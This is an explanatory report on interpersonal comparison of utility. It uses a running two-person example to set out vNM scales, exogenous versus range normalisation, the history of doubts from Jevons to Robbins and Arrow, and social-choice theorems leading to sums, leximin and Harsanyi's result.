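# Interpersonal Comparison of Utility: Fixing the Unit from Outside or from the Choice Problem

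## What does it take to add up two people's utilities?

Interpersonal comparison of utility means setting one person's gains, losses or well-being against another's. Economists and moral philosophers need such comparisons when a decision helps some people and harms others and they want to judge it by its total effect. If a new road saves commuters an hour a week but keeps the people beside it awake, the claim that the commuters gain more than the neighbours lose is such a comparison. In modern economics, utility is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. A person's preferences only partly determine these numbers, and they leave open the part needed to add one person's utility to another's.

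The numbers come from choices under risk. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of one thing and a 40% chance of another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent a person's preferences over lotteries. She must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her rankings must not form a cycle. If she ranks one outcome between two others, some lottery over the better and the worse must be exactly as good to her as the one in between. Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others must not reverse her preference between them. If she meets these conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. These numbers are her von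 Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

One can find a person's utilities by the procedure that Karni and Weymark (2024) use for their own scale in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*. The outcome she likes least has utility 0, and the one she likes best has utility 1. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability π at which she is indifferent between having x for certain and holding a lottery that yields her best outcome with probability π and her worst otherwise.

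The choice of 0 and 1 is a convenience. Let u be any vNM utility for a person, and let v = au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The expected value of v for a lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so v ranks all lotteries in the same order as u and represents the same preferences. Conversely, any vNM utility v for these preferences is the 0–1 utility multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This is because v must give outcome x the same value as the lottery that matches it, which means v(x) = v(worst) + π(x) × [v(best) − v(worst)]. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with a setting the size of a degree and b setting where zero falls.

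### Ann, Ben and three options

Suppose one of three options, A, M or B, will apply to both Ann and Ben. Their utilities, with Ann's listed first, are (10, 0) for A, (6, 3) for M and (0, 5) for B.

Ann likes A best and B least, and is indifferent between M for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of B, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Ben likes B best and A least, and is indifferent between M for certain and a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of A, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. Both prefer M to tossing a coin between A and B. But all three options lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other option, and no lottery over the options, is better for one of them without being worse for the other. Ann and Ben therefore cannot choose among the three by unanimous agreement, which is why one might want to add their utilities.

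The sums are 10 for A, 9 for M and 5 for B, so A comes first. But Ben's top score didn't have to be 5. The numbers 0, 6, 10 describe his preferences equally well, and so do 0, 12, 20. The table shows the totals with Ben's utilities unchanged, doubled and quadrupled.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum, Ben × 2 | Sum, Ben × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
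| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If k is the number that multiplies Ben's scale, A has the highest total when k is below 4/3, M when k is between 4/3 and 3, and B when k is above 3. Ann's and Ben's preferences are the same in all three cases.

Changing b, by contrast, does not affect the ranking. If we add 100 to all of Ben's utilities, the sums become 110, 109 and 105. Every total rises by 100, so the gaps between them stay the same. This holds in general if the same people exist under every option. If the number of people differs between options, an added constant is counted more times in some totals than in others and can change the ranking.

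With n people there are thus 2n arbitrary constants, a zero and a unit for each. The n zeros do not affect a ranking by sums, and neither does a factor common to everybody, so n − 1 ratios remain to be settled. For Ann and Ben that is a single number, an exchange rate between a step on her scale and a step on his. Building this number into the utilities, as the table does, gives the same ranking as leaving the utilities alone and multiplying Ben's gains by a welfare weight before adding. For this reason, as Karni and Weymark point out, the size of a welfare weight depends on which utility functions represent the people. Giving everyone a weight of 1 therefore does not guarantee impartiality, since it selects A if Ben's utilities are 0, 3, 5 and B if they are 0, 12, 20.

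### Units and levels

A ranking by sums compares differences. Going from M to A, Ann gains 4 and Ben loses 3, so A has the higher total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this a unit comparison, a statement about the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's. A level comparison is a statement that one person is at least as well off under some option as another person is under the same or a different option. "Ben is worse off than Ann under M" is a level comparison, and a common unit is not enough to make it meaningful.

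Suppose we rank the options by the utility of whoever is worst off. On the original numbers, the lowest utility is 0 under A, 3 under M and 0 under B, so M ranks first. If we add 10 to all of Ben's utilities, the pairs for A, M and B become (10, 10), (6, 13) and (0, 15). The lowest utilities are now 10, 6 and 0, so A ranks first. The constant b changes this ranking, although it did not change the order of the sums.

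We can't tell which option has the largest total from comparable levels alone, just as we can't tell who is worst off from comparable units alone. If we take the square root of every number in the original example, whoever was better off before is still better off, both within each option and across options. But the totals become about 3.2 for A, 4.2 for M and 2.2 for B, so M now has the largest total instead of A.

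The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction in terms of which changes to the numbers lose no information. If each person can have their own a and b, no comparison between people is meaningful. If a must be the same for everyone but b can differ, unit comparisons are meaningful. If both a and b must be the same for everyone, level comparisons are meaningful too.

The square roots also raise a doubt about the vNM scale. They are not vNM utilities, because their expected values no longer track what Ann and Ben choose. But the square root of each lottery's expected utility would still rank the lotteries correctly. Amartya Sen and John Weymark use this to argue that a difference in vNM utility need not measure how much a person gains. Comparing gains therefore raises two questions, whether vNM differences measure one person's gains and whether those gains can be compared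 between people. Karni and Weymark answer yes to both, and they present this as a normative judgment that the theory of choice under risk does not supply.

### Two sources for the unit

A normalisation is a rule that picks one scale for each person, out of the many that fit their preferences, by fixing its unit and, where needed, its zero. Normalisations differ mainly in where the unit comes from.

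An exogenous normalisation takes the unit of utility from a standard independent of the problem's options and preferences. For example, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, observe that in models of congested roads every driver's loss is measured in minutes of travel, so adding the minutes needs no further argument about comparability. One can then condemn an arrangement in which one driver has a road to himself and everyone else crowds onto the other, even though any change would slow that driver down.

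If we read Ann's and Ben's scales as hundreds of dollars, Ann would pay up to $1,000 to have A instead of B, and Ben would pay up to $500 to have B instead of A. The sums of 10, 9 and 5 are then amounts of money, and A wins. This reading assumes that another hundred dollars adds exactly one to each person's utility, whatever they already have and whichever option comes about. The standard is exogenous because the dollar, unlike the $1,000 Ann would pay, does not depend on what she wants.

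Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalize this idea. In their opening example, each person's utility is the quantity of one good plus a function of another good, and that function may vary from person to person. Giving anyone t more units of the first good therefore raises their utility by t. The operation "add t units" is defined without reference to anyone's tastes, and it serves as the common measure. It determines each person's utility up to an added constant, which makes units comparable but not levels. More than one such measure may fit the same people. The resulting sums will then generally rank the options differently, and choosing between them requires a further economic or ethical reason.

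An endogenous normalisation computes the unit from people's preferences over the options in the problem. The best known is range normalisation, which sets the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and of their best to 1. Dividing Ann's utilities by 10 and Ben's by 5 gives A = (1, 0), M = (0.6, 0.6) and B = (0, 1). The sums are 1, 1.2 and 1, so M wins. This corresponds to k = 2 in the table. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named the rule of adding these utilities and derived it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

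The 0–1 numbers can be interpreted in terms of risk. Ann's preference for A over M measures 0.4 because moving from M to A is equivalent, for her, to a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. Ben's preference for M over A measures 0.6 in the same way. Relative utilitarianism counts a percentage point for Ann the same as a percentage point for Ben. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

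The two normalisations therefore respond to different facts. Suppose Ben would pay up to $5,000 for B over A and $3,000 for M over A, but his preferences among lotteries over the three options are unchanged. In hundreds of dollars, the options are now (10, 0), (6, 30) and (0, 50), and B wins by a wide margin. On the 0–1 scale, Ben's numbers are still 0, 0.6 and 1 because he is still indifferent between M and a 60% chance of B, so M still wins.

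### A range that stays put when the menu changes

Range normalisation needs a set of options over which to take each person's best and worst. Call this the reference set. It may be the menu, meaning the options that people can choose now, but it does not have to be. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from a fixed set of all possible alternatives, of which only some are feasible on a given occasion, and characterise a rule for each choice. One takes the 0–1 range over the menu, and they call it "menu contingent". The other takes it over everything possible, and they call it "setting contingent". (A person indifferent among all the options in the reference set has no range to divide by, and they assign that person 0 throughout.)

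The setting-contingent rule fits neither kind of normalisation neatly. Its unit comes from preferences, as on any 0–1 scale. If the wide set held something that Ann valued at 20 on her original scale, her scores on A, M and B would all be half as large. But adding or removing menu options does not change the exchange rate between Ann and Ben. In this respect the rule is like a dollar scale and unlike a scale based on the range over the menu, where such changes can alter the rate.

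Dhillon and Mertens intend their set of alternatives to be wide enough to include each person's best and worst within a "universal" set. Uzi Segal, who studies the division of a stock of goods, allows the whole stock to be left undivided, which gives everyone a natural worst case. Gonczarowski and Segev say both approaches assume an "exogenous meaningful minimum point". Their own scale instead uses each person's range over the Pareto frontier alone. Peitler and Schlag also use "exogenous" for a related model by Yves Sprumont, in which a set of relevant outcomes is given as part of the problem. They object that a planner free to handpick that set could justify nearly any decision. In all of these cases, "exogenous" describes the reference set or its lowest point, and the length of the step from 0 to 1 still depends on what each person prefers.

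This report classifies normalisations by the source of the unit. A 0–1 range is an endogenous normalisation whether it is taken over a fixed wide set or over the menu. The reference set is fixed in the first case and varies with the menu in the second. A unit is exogenous only if its size would be the same even if Ann and Ben wanted entirely different things, as with minutes or dollars.

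## Why did economists come to doubt the comparison?

Every normalisation sets an exchange rate between one person's scale and another's. For much of the twentieth century, most economists believed that no such rate could have a scientific basis, and they gave three reasons that are easy to confuse. Some said there is no fact about whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. Some said there may be a fact, but nobody can find out what it is. Others said the comparison is a value judgement. These reasons support each other less than they seem to. For instance, if there is a fact that nobody can find out, the comparison is still meaningful.

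### From Bentham to Pareto

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. His doctrine depends on adding up different people's happiness, and he compared their happiness freely. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, cites his claims that the richer of two people is the happier, and that a king is happier than the average of a thousand farmers. Yet Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with a passage in which Bentham calls such adding vain. One man's happiness will never be another man's, Bentham wrote, so you might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". This is an objection to adding happiness, not to comparing it. Twenty apples may weigh more than twenty pears, and ranking by total happiness needs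 only a common measure like weight, even though nobody experiences the total.

William Stanley Jevons doubted the comparison itself in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), one of the books that rebuilt the theory of prices on the utility of a little more of each good. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling. This is the same problem as the arbitrary unit of Ben's scale, with feelings in place of numbers. Jevons concluded that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind".

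Jevons was optimistic about measurement in general. He pointed out that electricity had gone from a vague notion to an exact quantity within about fifty years, and he thought prices register the strength of people's motives much as a pendulum registers gravity. But in his explanation of prices, each person compares only their own pleasures. A buyer stops buying when a little more of the good would please him exactly as much as the money it costs. This does not require weighing the buyer's pleasure against the seller's, so Jevons could leave that comparison out. He did not call it meaningless, and he accepted the utilitarian standard of right and wrong, which requires it. When he borrowed Bentham's list of the features that determine the value of a pleasure, he set aside "extent", the number of people affected, as a matter for morals rather than economics.

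Francis Edgeworth took up the moral question ten years later, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), and came to the opposite conclusion. He wrote that comparisons "can no longer be shirked" if there is to be any systematic morality, since both just distribution and the question of population require them. But he did not think that people have equal capacities for happiness, and Drakopoulos gives this as the main reason he rejected progressive taxation, which takes a larger share of larger incomes. The case for redistribution needs both comparison and the further assumption that rich and poor are about equally good at turning income into happiness. Alfred Marshall made something like this assumption when he wrote that a pound's worth of satisfaction means much more to an ordinary poor man than to an ordinary rich one, and his remark became the standard justification for progressive taxes.

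The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto went further than Jevons. He held that the utilities of different people are quantities of different kinds, and that a sum of them "has no meaning". On this view, there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. But when Pareto discussed how a collectivist society should distribute goods, he assumed that someone had solved the problem of comparison.

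### Robbins and Arrow

In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins attacked a common argument for redistribution. According to this argument, the more someone has of a good, the less he values another unit of it, so he values another pound less as his income rises. A pound is therefore worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving pounds from rich to poor raises total utility, provided that output does not suffer. Robbins accepted that one person can rank the uses of his own money. He objected to the step from "a man values an extra pound less as his own income rises" to "a rich man values it less than a poorer man does".

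Robbins compared two disagreements to show why observation can't establish that one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking A and B won't settle it, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either. Robbins then imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a caste he considers inferior. Robbins wrote that we might find this hateful, but we could not show that the man was wrong or that we were right.

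Robbins drew two different conclusions from these examples. In one place he writes that the assumptions behind redistribution can never be verified, "whether they are true or false", which implies that they are one or the other. Two pages later he calls the comparison "essentially normative" because it involves an element of convention. As evidence, he observes that people at different times and places have made very different assumptions about who feels how much. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, notes that Robbins nevertheless kept comparisons apart from value judgements proper. Saying that a policy raises total satisfaction already goes beyond science, and saying that we ought to adopt whatever raises it is a further unscientific step. When the economist Roy Harrod reopened the matter, Robbins's 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, described the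 practical implications of their differences as very slender. An article in Mises Wire, an online magazine of free-market economics, points out that Robbins did not rule out comparisons as meaningless in that comment.

Robbins's fellow economists mostly disliked the *Essay*, according to Scarantino, but within seven years they began to do what it recommended. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had both belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, launched the New Welfare Economics. It aimed to judge policies without comparing utilities, for example by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow built his theory of social choice on the view that the comparison of utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in List 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). Arrow's theorem, that no rule for combining preferences can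 meet a few modest conditions, depends on leaving such comparisons out. Robbins had allowed that an untestable comparison might be true, but Arrow, like Pareto, did not. Both positions were still based on Jevons's observation that choices do not reveal the unit.

### Does missing evidence mean there is no fact?

List separates two ideas that are blurred in this history. Evidence *underdetermines* a theory when both the theory and a rival that contradicts it fit all the evidence. The matter is *indeterminate* if, in addition, no independent fact makes one of the rivals true. The philosopher W. V. Quine, for example, thought that more than one theory of physics would fit all possible observations, but he did not conclude that physics has no facts.

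List tests how far evidence could settle the comparison by assuming more of it than anyone could collect. Even complete rankings of options and lotteries do not fix the unit, so List adds bodily signs, such as facial expressions or neural activity, which grow stronger as a person's gain grows and which an instrument reads on one scale for everybody. Suppose that Ann's gain from getting A instead of M and Ben's gain from getting M instead of A produce the same reading. The gains may be equal, but the readings fit just as well if Ben gains ten times as much as Ann and his body shows only a tenth of what hers would for the same gain. Even a perfect instrument therefore could not rule out Jevons's thousandfold difference.

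Comparing people's feelings by their visible signs requires assuming that the same feeling produces the same signs in everyone, and List describes three attitudes to that assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because feelings depend on the body in the same way in everyone. A pragmatist adopts it as good method. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people behave alike in all relevant respects, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. A sceptic replies that science gives us no reason to assume either that people are alike in this way or that they differ.

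List thinks that people's utilities can be compared even if the sceptic is right that no fact settles the comparison. He draws an analogy with translation. In Quine's example, a linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language assent to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation can be made to fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the rest of the dictionary. Quine concluded that no fact selects one translation, but people still translate, and convention and simplicity lead them to choose "rabbit". List argues that one can choose between utility scales in a similar way, by adopting the rule that like signs mean like feelings. Or one can choose two conditions, such as deprivation and having all the goods one could want, and stipulate that the step from one to the other is equally large for everyone. He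 offers this as an argument that comparisons are possible in principle, without claiming that people actually make them this way.

Harsanyi's rule deals fairly well with the man who claims that his caste is ten times as capable of happiness as others. Nobody can refute him, but scientists routinely discard untestable complications without refuting them. If he and his supposed inferiors react alike to food, injury and loss, the tenfold difference explains nothing. The rule is much less useful when people react differently. If Ben winces at what Ann shrugs off, he may feel more or he may show more, and neither explanation is simpler. The rule also cannot tell us which evidence to trust when facial expressions and brain scans disagree.

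Arrow and Pareto were right to deny that comparisons of utility between people have meaning if "utility" refers to vNM utilities taken alone. If it refers to a feeling, their denial also requires the principle that a statement has no meaning if no observation could settle it. Anyone who accepts that principle must also give up Jevons's thought that Ben may secretly feel a thousand times more than Ann, since no observation could settle that either.

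In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Yew-Kwang Ng argues that economists should return to studying feelings. He asks readers to consider their present situation, the same situation plus an ant bite, and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. The gap between the bite and the acid is surely larger than the gap between the bite and no bite, so he concludes that a person's utility is more than a ranking. He also argues that the belief that we cannot know other people's minds rests on a belief in souls. If mental life has a biological basis, as evolution and split-brain experiments suggest, then another person's happiness can in principle be studied. His own method of measurement starts from the smallest differences in pleasure that people can notice, which Edgeworth had assumed to be equal for everyone.

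Hardly anyone doubts that a woman in the acid suffers more than a neighbour with an ant bite, which is good reason to think that comparisons of feeling are meaningful. The same example is much weaker support for the fine comparisons that close decisions require. The argument about brains makes it likely that two people with identical brains are equally happy, but real brains differ, and someone must still judge which differences mean more happiness. Ng concedes that happiness is far harder to measure than preferences, and for most policy questions he would add up what people are willing to pay.

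### Is the comparison a value judgement?

Suppose Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses. Someone who wants the largest total of happiness will favour the change, and someone who wants the smallest will oppose it. Ng argues that the comparison cannot contain a recommendation, since both people rely on it. He calls it a subjective judgement of fact.

Davis (1992), in *Interpretation of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, finds a gap in Robbins's reasoning at the same point. Robbins showed at most that comparisons involve conventions. But preferring the simpler of two explanations also relies on a standard that facts alone cannot justify, and this preference is not a judgment about welfare or justice. Davis also makes a bolder claim, that the idea of a utility comparison includes a recommendation to carry out transfers that raise the total, just as calling someone an airline pilot implies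 that she ought not to crash the plane. Ng's example counts against this, because a person who wanted to do as much harm as possible would also need accurate comparisons, but would use them for the opposite purpose.

Part of Robbins's claim holds up. Where the evidence runs out, somebody has to choose the rate, possibly for moral reasons, and the choice affects who gets what. Robbins describes Western democracies as agreeing to assume, for purposes of public finance, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume equal responsibility. When people adopt a rate in order to treat each other as equals, that reason makes it an ethical decision, but someone else could propose the same rate as an estimate.

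### Comparisons in daily life and in policy

People make these comparisons every day, as Robbins admitted. List gives the example of a cook who decides against a pâté that one guest mildly likes because another finds it revolting. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, point out that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about comparing utilities scientifically, yet filled his theory with people who compare without difficulty. They observe that someone who gives a gift makes no more of a scientific claim than someone who chooses apples over tangerines.

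Edgeworth modelled a person who cares about someone else as maximising her own utility plus the other person's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". We cannot infer the exchange rate between Ann's utility and Ben's from her behaviour, because if we double all of Ben's utilities and halve her coefficient, the formula predicts the same choices. Her generosity shows how much his gains weigh with her, but we cannot separate how large she thinks they are from how much she cares about him.

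Governments also compare utilities, according to Drakopoulos, who finds it inconsistent that economists reject comparison in theory while accepting progressive taxes and national insurance. He sorts economists into three groups: those who think comparison is a value judgement and want it kept out of policy advice, those who think it is a value judgement and use it anyway, and those who count it as part of science. The inconsistency applies only to people who defend such policies by their effect on total utility. One can also support a progressive tax because it keeps the peace or because one thinks it fair, and Robbins allowed for both justifications. Binmore agrees with Harsanyi and others that if utilities could not sensibly be compared at all, rational ethics would have little or no content. This is a good reason to look hard for a basis of comparison, but it doesn't show that one exists.

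### What a normalisation may claim

Range normalisation set the exchange rate between Ann and Ben at 2 and ranked M first. If there is a fact about how their feelings compare, the 2 is an estimate and may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 4. Then B totals 20 on Ann's scale and M only 18, so choosing M loses 2 units of well-being, even if Jevons is right that nobody could ever detect the loss. Anyone who offers the 2 as a measurement therefore needs evidence, beyond Ann's and Ben's preferences, that the difference between worst and best feels the same to both.

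Someone who defends the rate of 2 as a convention claims much less. They can say that the rule is simple, uses only preferences and works the same way for everyone. Someone who proposes 4 instead makes no factual mistake, and M's score of 1.2 does not measure anything that Ann and Ben feel. If the 2 is an ethical decision, its defender has to argue that it is fair to count each person's gain as a share of what that person stands to win or lose. Evidence about feelings then matters only if the defender's argument for fairness relies on feelings.

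An exogenous unit does not avoid these questions. The total minutes that drivers lose in traffic can be measured whatever one believes about other minds. But treating a lost minute as equally important to every driver requires a further claim, and anyone who defends that claim must also present it as a measurement, a convention or an ethical decision.

List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman thought range normalisation, which puts each person's utility on a 0–1 scale, is right if utility means how far a person's preferences are satisfied. But Hausman did not think that this is the quantity utilitarians need. On such a scale, a man who mildly prefers tea and a man who desperately needs a kidney both score 1 when they get what they want.

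## What can be decided with each degree of comparability?

Without an exchange rate between their scales, Ann and Ben can still drop any option that both like less than another, but this doesn't eliminate A, M or B. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule settles such conflicts using only each person's ranking of the options, and is otherwise reasonable, it must let one person decide everything.

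### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's rule takes everybody's ranking and returns a ranking for society, which may contain ties but no cycles. It must give an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank the preferred option higher (the Pareto condition). Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA). There must also be no dictator, whom Bossert and Weymark (2004), in *Utility in Social Choice*, describe as someone whose strict preference between any two options always becomes society's. With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

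The proof for two people is short. Suppose Ann prefers A to M, Ben prefers M to A, and the rule ranks A first. By independence, it must do so whatever either of them thinks of B, including when Ann's order is A, M, B and Ben's is M, B, A. In that case the rule ranks A above M by assumption and M above B because both people do, so it must rank A above B, although Ben prefers B. By independence again, Ann's preference prevails whenever she prefers A to B and Ben disagrees. Repeating the step with other orders extends this to every pair, so Ann is a dictator. If the rule had ranked M first, the same argument would have made Ben the dictator. A tie between A and M is impossible, because it would also put A above B in the case above, which would make Ann a dictator and contradict the tie.

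### Why strength of preference is not enough

Arrow's rule uses less information than Ann and Ben can provide. Their vNM utilities also show how strongly each prefers one option to another, relative to a third. In 1970 Amartya Sen introduced a framework that can use this information. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a ranking for society. An *invariance condition* requires the rule to return the same ranking for any two lists that contain the same information. For example, if only vNM preferences count, multiplying Ben's utilities by 2 must not change society's ranking.

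Sen found that Arrow's result still holds after the change. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, state the theorem as follows. Suppose a rule handles every list of utility functions, satisfies the Pareto condition, and ranks two options using only the utilities people get from those two (binary independence, the version of IIA for utilities). If its ranking also stays the same when we change each person's zero and unit separately, then the rule has a dictator.

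This is because a vNM scale gives information beyond order only when there are at least three options. Ann's step from M to A is 0.4 of her step from B to A. If we may look only at A and M, we have no other step to compare with the step from M to A, and we can make that step any size by choosing the unit. Her 10 and 6 could equally be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. We then know only that Ann prefers A and Ben prefers M, which is the same information that was available to Arrow's rule.

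Without comparable units, a rule that avoids a dictator has to give up another condition, usually binary independence. Range normalisation gives it up, because the 0.4 and 0.6 it assigns to Ann's and Ben's preferences between A and M depend on where B lies. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, also give up binary independence in their rule for deciding which households must cut their solar output when the local grid is overloaded. They doubt that an extra kilowatt is worth the same to every household, so they do not compare utilities directly. They measure each household's gain as a share of the distance between a guaranteed minimum and the most it could get, and they make the smallest share as large as possible.

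Giving up independence does not guarantee a sensible result. d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine three selfish people dividing a cake, where one gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it. Among these divisions, the Borda count favors those that give less to the person with the smallest slice, since two people gain and only one loses. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept the Borda count as a voting method but not as a way to judge whether an outcome is good.

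### Comparable units

The other option is to allow comparisons. In the table, U is a person's utility. Constants and functions with a subscript i may differ from person to person, and those without one are the same for everyone. Every b is positive and every φ is an increasing function.

| What people can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Where the theorems lead |
|---|---|---|
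| Nothing between people, only each person's order | φᵢ(Uᵢ) | A dictator |
| Nothing between people, but each person's own differences | aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ | A dictator |
| Units | aᵢ + bUᵢ | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | φ(Uᵢ) | Priority to the worst off |
| Units and levels | a + bUᵢ | Sums, priority to the worst off, and mixtures |

The more changes to the utility functions a rule must ignore, the less information it can use and the fewer rules remain. Each result also needs further conditions, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain the most important one, *welfarism*, in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. A welfarist rule ranks options by people's utilities alone. A rule must be welfarist if it handles every list of utility functions, satisfies binary independence, and treats two options as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Rights, promises and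 the history behind an outcome can then matter only through their effects on utility.

If a welfarist rule with comparable units also satisfies the Pareto condition and anonymity, it must rank options by the sum of utilities. Anonymity means that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a proof that they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. We can illustrate it with Ann and Ben, whose utilities are (10, 0) under A and (6, 3) under M. An option A′ that is worse than A by 0.5 for each of them would give (9.5, −0.5), which has the same total as M. By anonymity, we can write both pairs in ascending order, as (−0.5, 9.5) for A′ and (3, 6) for M. Because the zeros are arbitrary, we can add 0.5 to both first numbers and subtract 6 from both second numbers, which gives (0, 3.5) and (3.5, 0). These are the same pair in a different order, so A′ and M must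 be equally good. Both people prefer A to A′, so by the Pareto condition A must rank above A′, and therefore above M.

Without anonymity, the Pareto condition and the requirement that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking lead to a weighted sum, but they do not determine the weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal on whatever scales we started with. If someone supplies Ben's utilities as 0, 6 and 10, the same proof puts M above A. The theorem shows that we should add utilities once we have a common unit, but not how to choose that unit.

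### Comparable levels

If only levels are comparable, the ranking must stay the same under any increasing change that we apply to everybody's numbers alike. Sums fail this test, since taking square roots moved the largest total from A to M. A rule based on who is worse off than whom passes. The best known is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off person under each option and, if they tie, the second worst off, and so on. On the original numbers, M again ranks first. A and B tie on the lowest utility, so leximin compares Ann's 10 under A with Ben's 5 under B and puts A second.

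d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin for three or more people. Besides comparable levels, they require that an option rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that people who are indifferent between two options have no influence on how society ranks them. For any two people, some conflict between them must also leave society indifferent. These conditions still permit the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best off. To exclude it they need only a mild condition, that in at least one conflict society does not side with the better-off person.

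Peter Hammond derived leximin without any invariance condition, by assuming much more about fairness. Suppose that only two people are affected and one of them is worse off under both options. Hammond's condition favours the option that is better for the worse-off person, no matter how little he gains and how much the other loses. Critics object to this feature of leximin.

### Comparable units and levels

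With both kinds of comparison available, a rule can take account of both the total and how it is distributed. Matt and colleagues give the general form for welfarist rules that are continuous and satisfy the Pareto condition. The score of an option is the average utility plus a function g of the differences between each person's utility and the average, where g must double whenever all of those differences double. If g is always zero, the rule ranks by the sum. If g is instead γ × (lowest utility − average), with γ between 0 and 1, the rule gives more weight to the worst off as γ rises, and when γ is 1 the score is the lowest utility. For Ann and Ben, A scores 5 − 5γ and M scores 4.5 − 1.5γ, so M overtakes A once γ exceeds 1/7.

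Much of this freedom disappears if we again require that indifferent people have no influence. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in the 1970s that the remaining rules for three or more people are then leximin, its mirror image and weighted sums (which may break ties in some other way). Utilitarians and defenders of priority for the worst off can therefore accept the same comparisons and nearly all of the same axioms, so better measurement of utility would not settle their dispute.

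Roberts (2006) complains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even this much comparability makes rules insensitive to a range of distributional issues. For example, some people hold that a gap matters less when everyone is well off. They might add up the square roots of utilities, which gives 3.2 for A and 4.2 for M. If we add 100 to everybody's utility, the totals become 20.49 for A and 20.44 for M, so A now ranks above M. The invariance condition rules this view out because it requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's zero moves by the same amount.

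Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, thinks that the condition rules out too much. Adding 100 to every utility could mean that we have moved the zero without changing Ann's or Ben's life. It could also mean that both of their lives are much better, which might be a reason to worry less about the gap between them. The numbers are identical, so a rule defined on numbers has to treat both cases alike. Sen noticed the same problem in 1977, when he pointed out that a doubling of everyone's utilities might be a real gain or just a smaller unit.

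Nebel's solution is to define the rule on degrees of well-being themselves, which stay the same when we change the unit, just as a mass stays the same whether we write it in grams or kilograms. The invariance conditions are then further principles about how to respond to real changes in well-being. Someone can think that levels are comparable and still hold that they don't matter morally. Nebel grants that, other things being equal, a theory is better if it satisfies the general principle behind these conditions, but he thinks one can reasonably reject that principle. He also finds a way around Arrow's theorem here, but a rule that gives weight to both Ann and Ben still trades her well-being against his at some rate, and someone has to choose that rate.

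### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi reached the sum differently, by placing a condition on society's choices under risk and assuming nothing about comparability. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then society's utility for any lottery is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. If society must also prefer one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

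Suppose a third option, C, gives Ann 5 and Ben 2.5. Both are indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, since the toss gives Ann half of 10 and Ben half of 5. Society must therefore be indifferent too. Because society's utility is a vNM utility, its score for C must be halfway between its scores for A and B. The same reasoning applies to every lottery, so society's score depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. When an option gives each of them the average of what they get from two others, its score must be the average of those two options' scores. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

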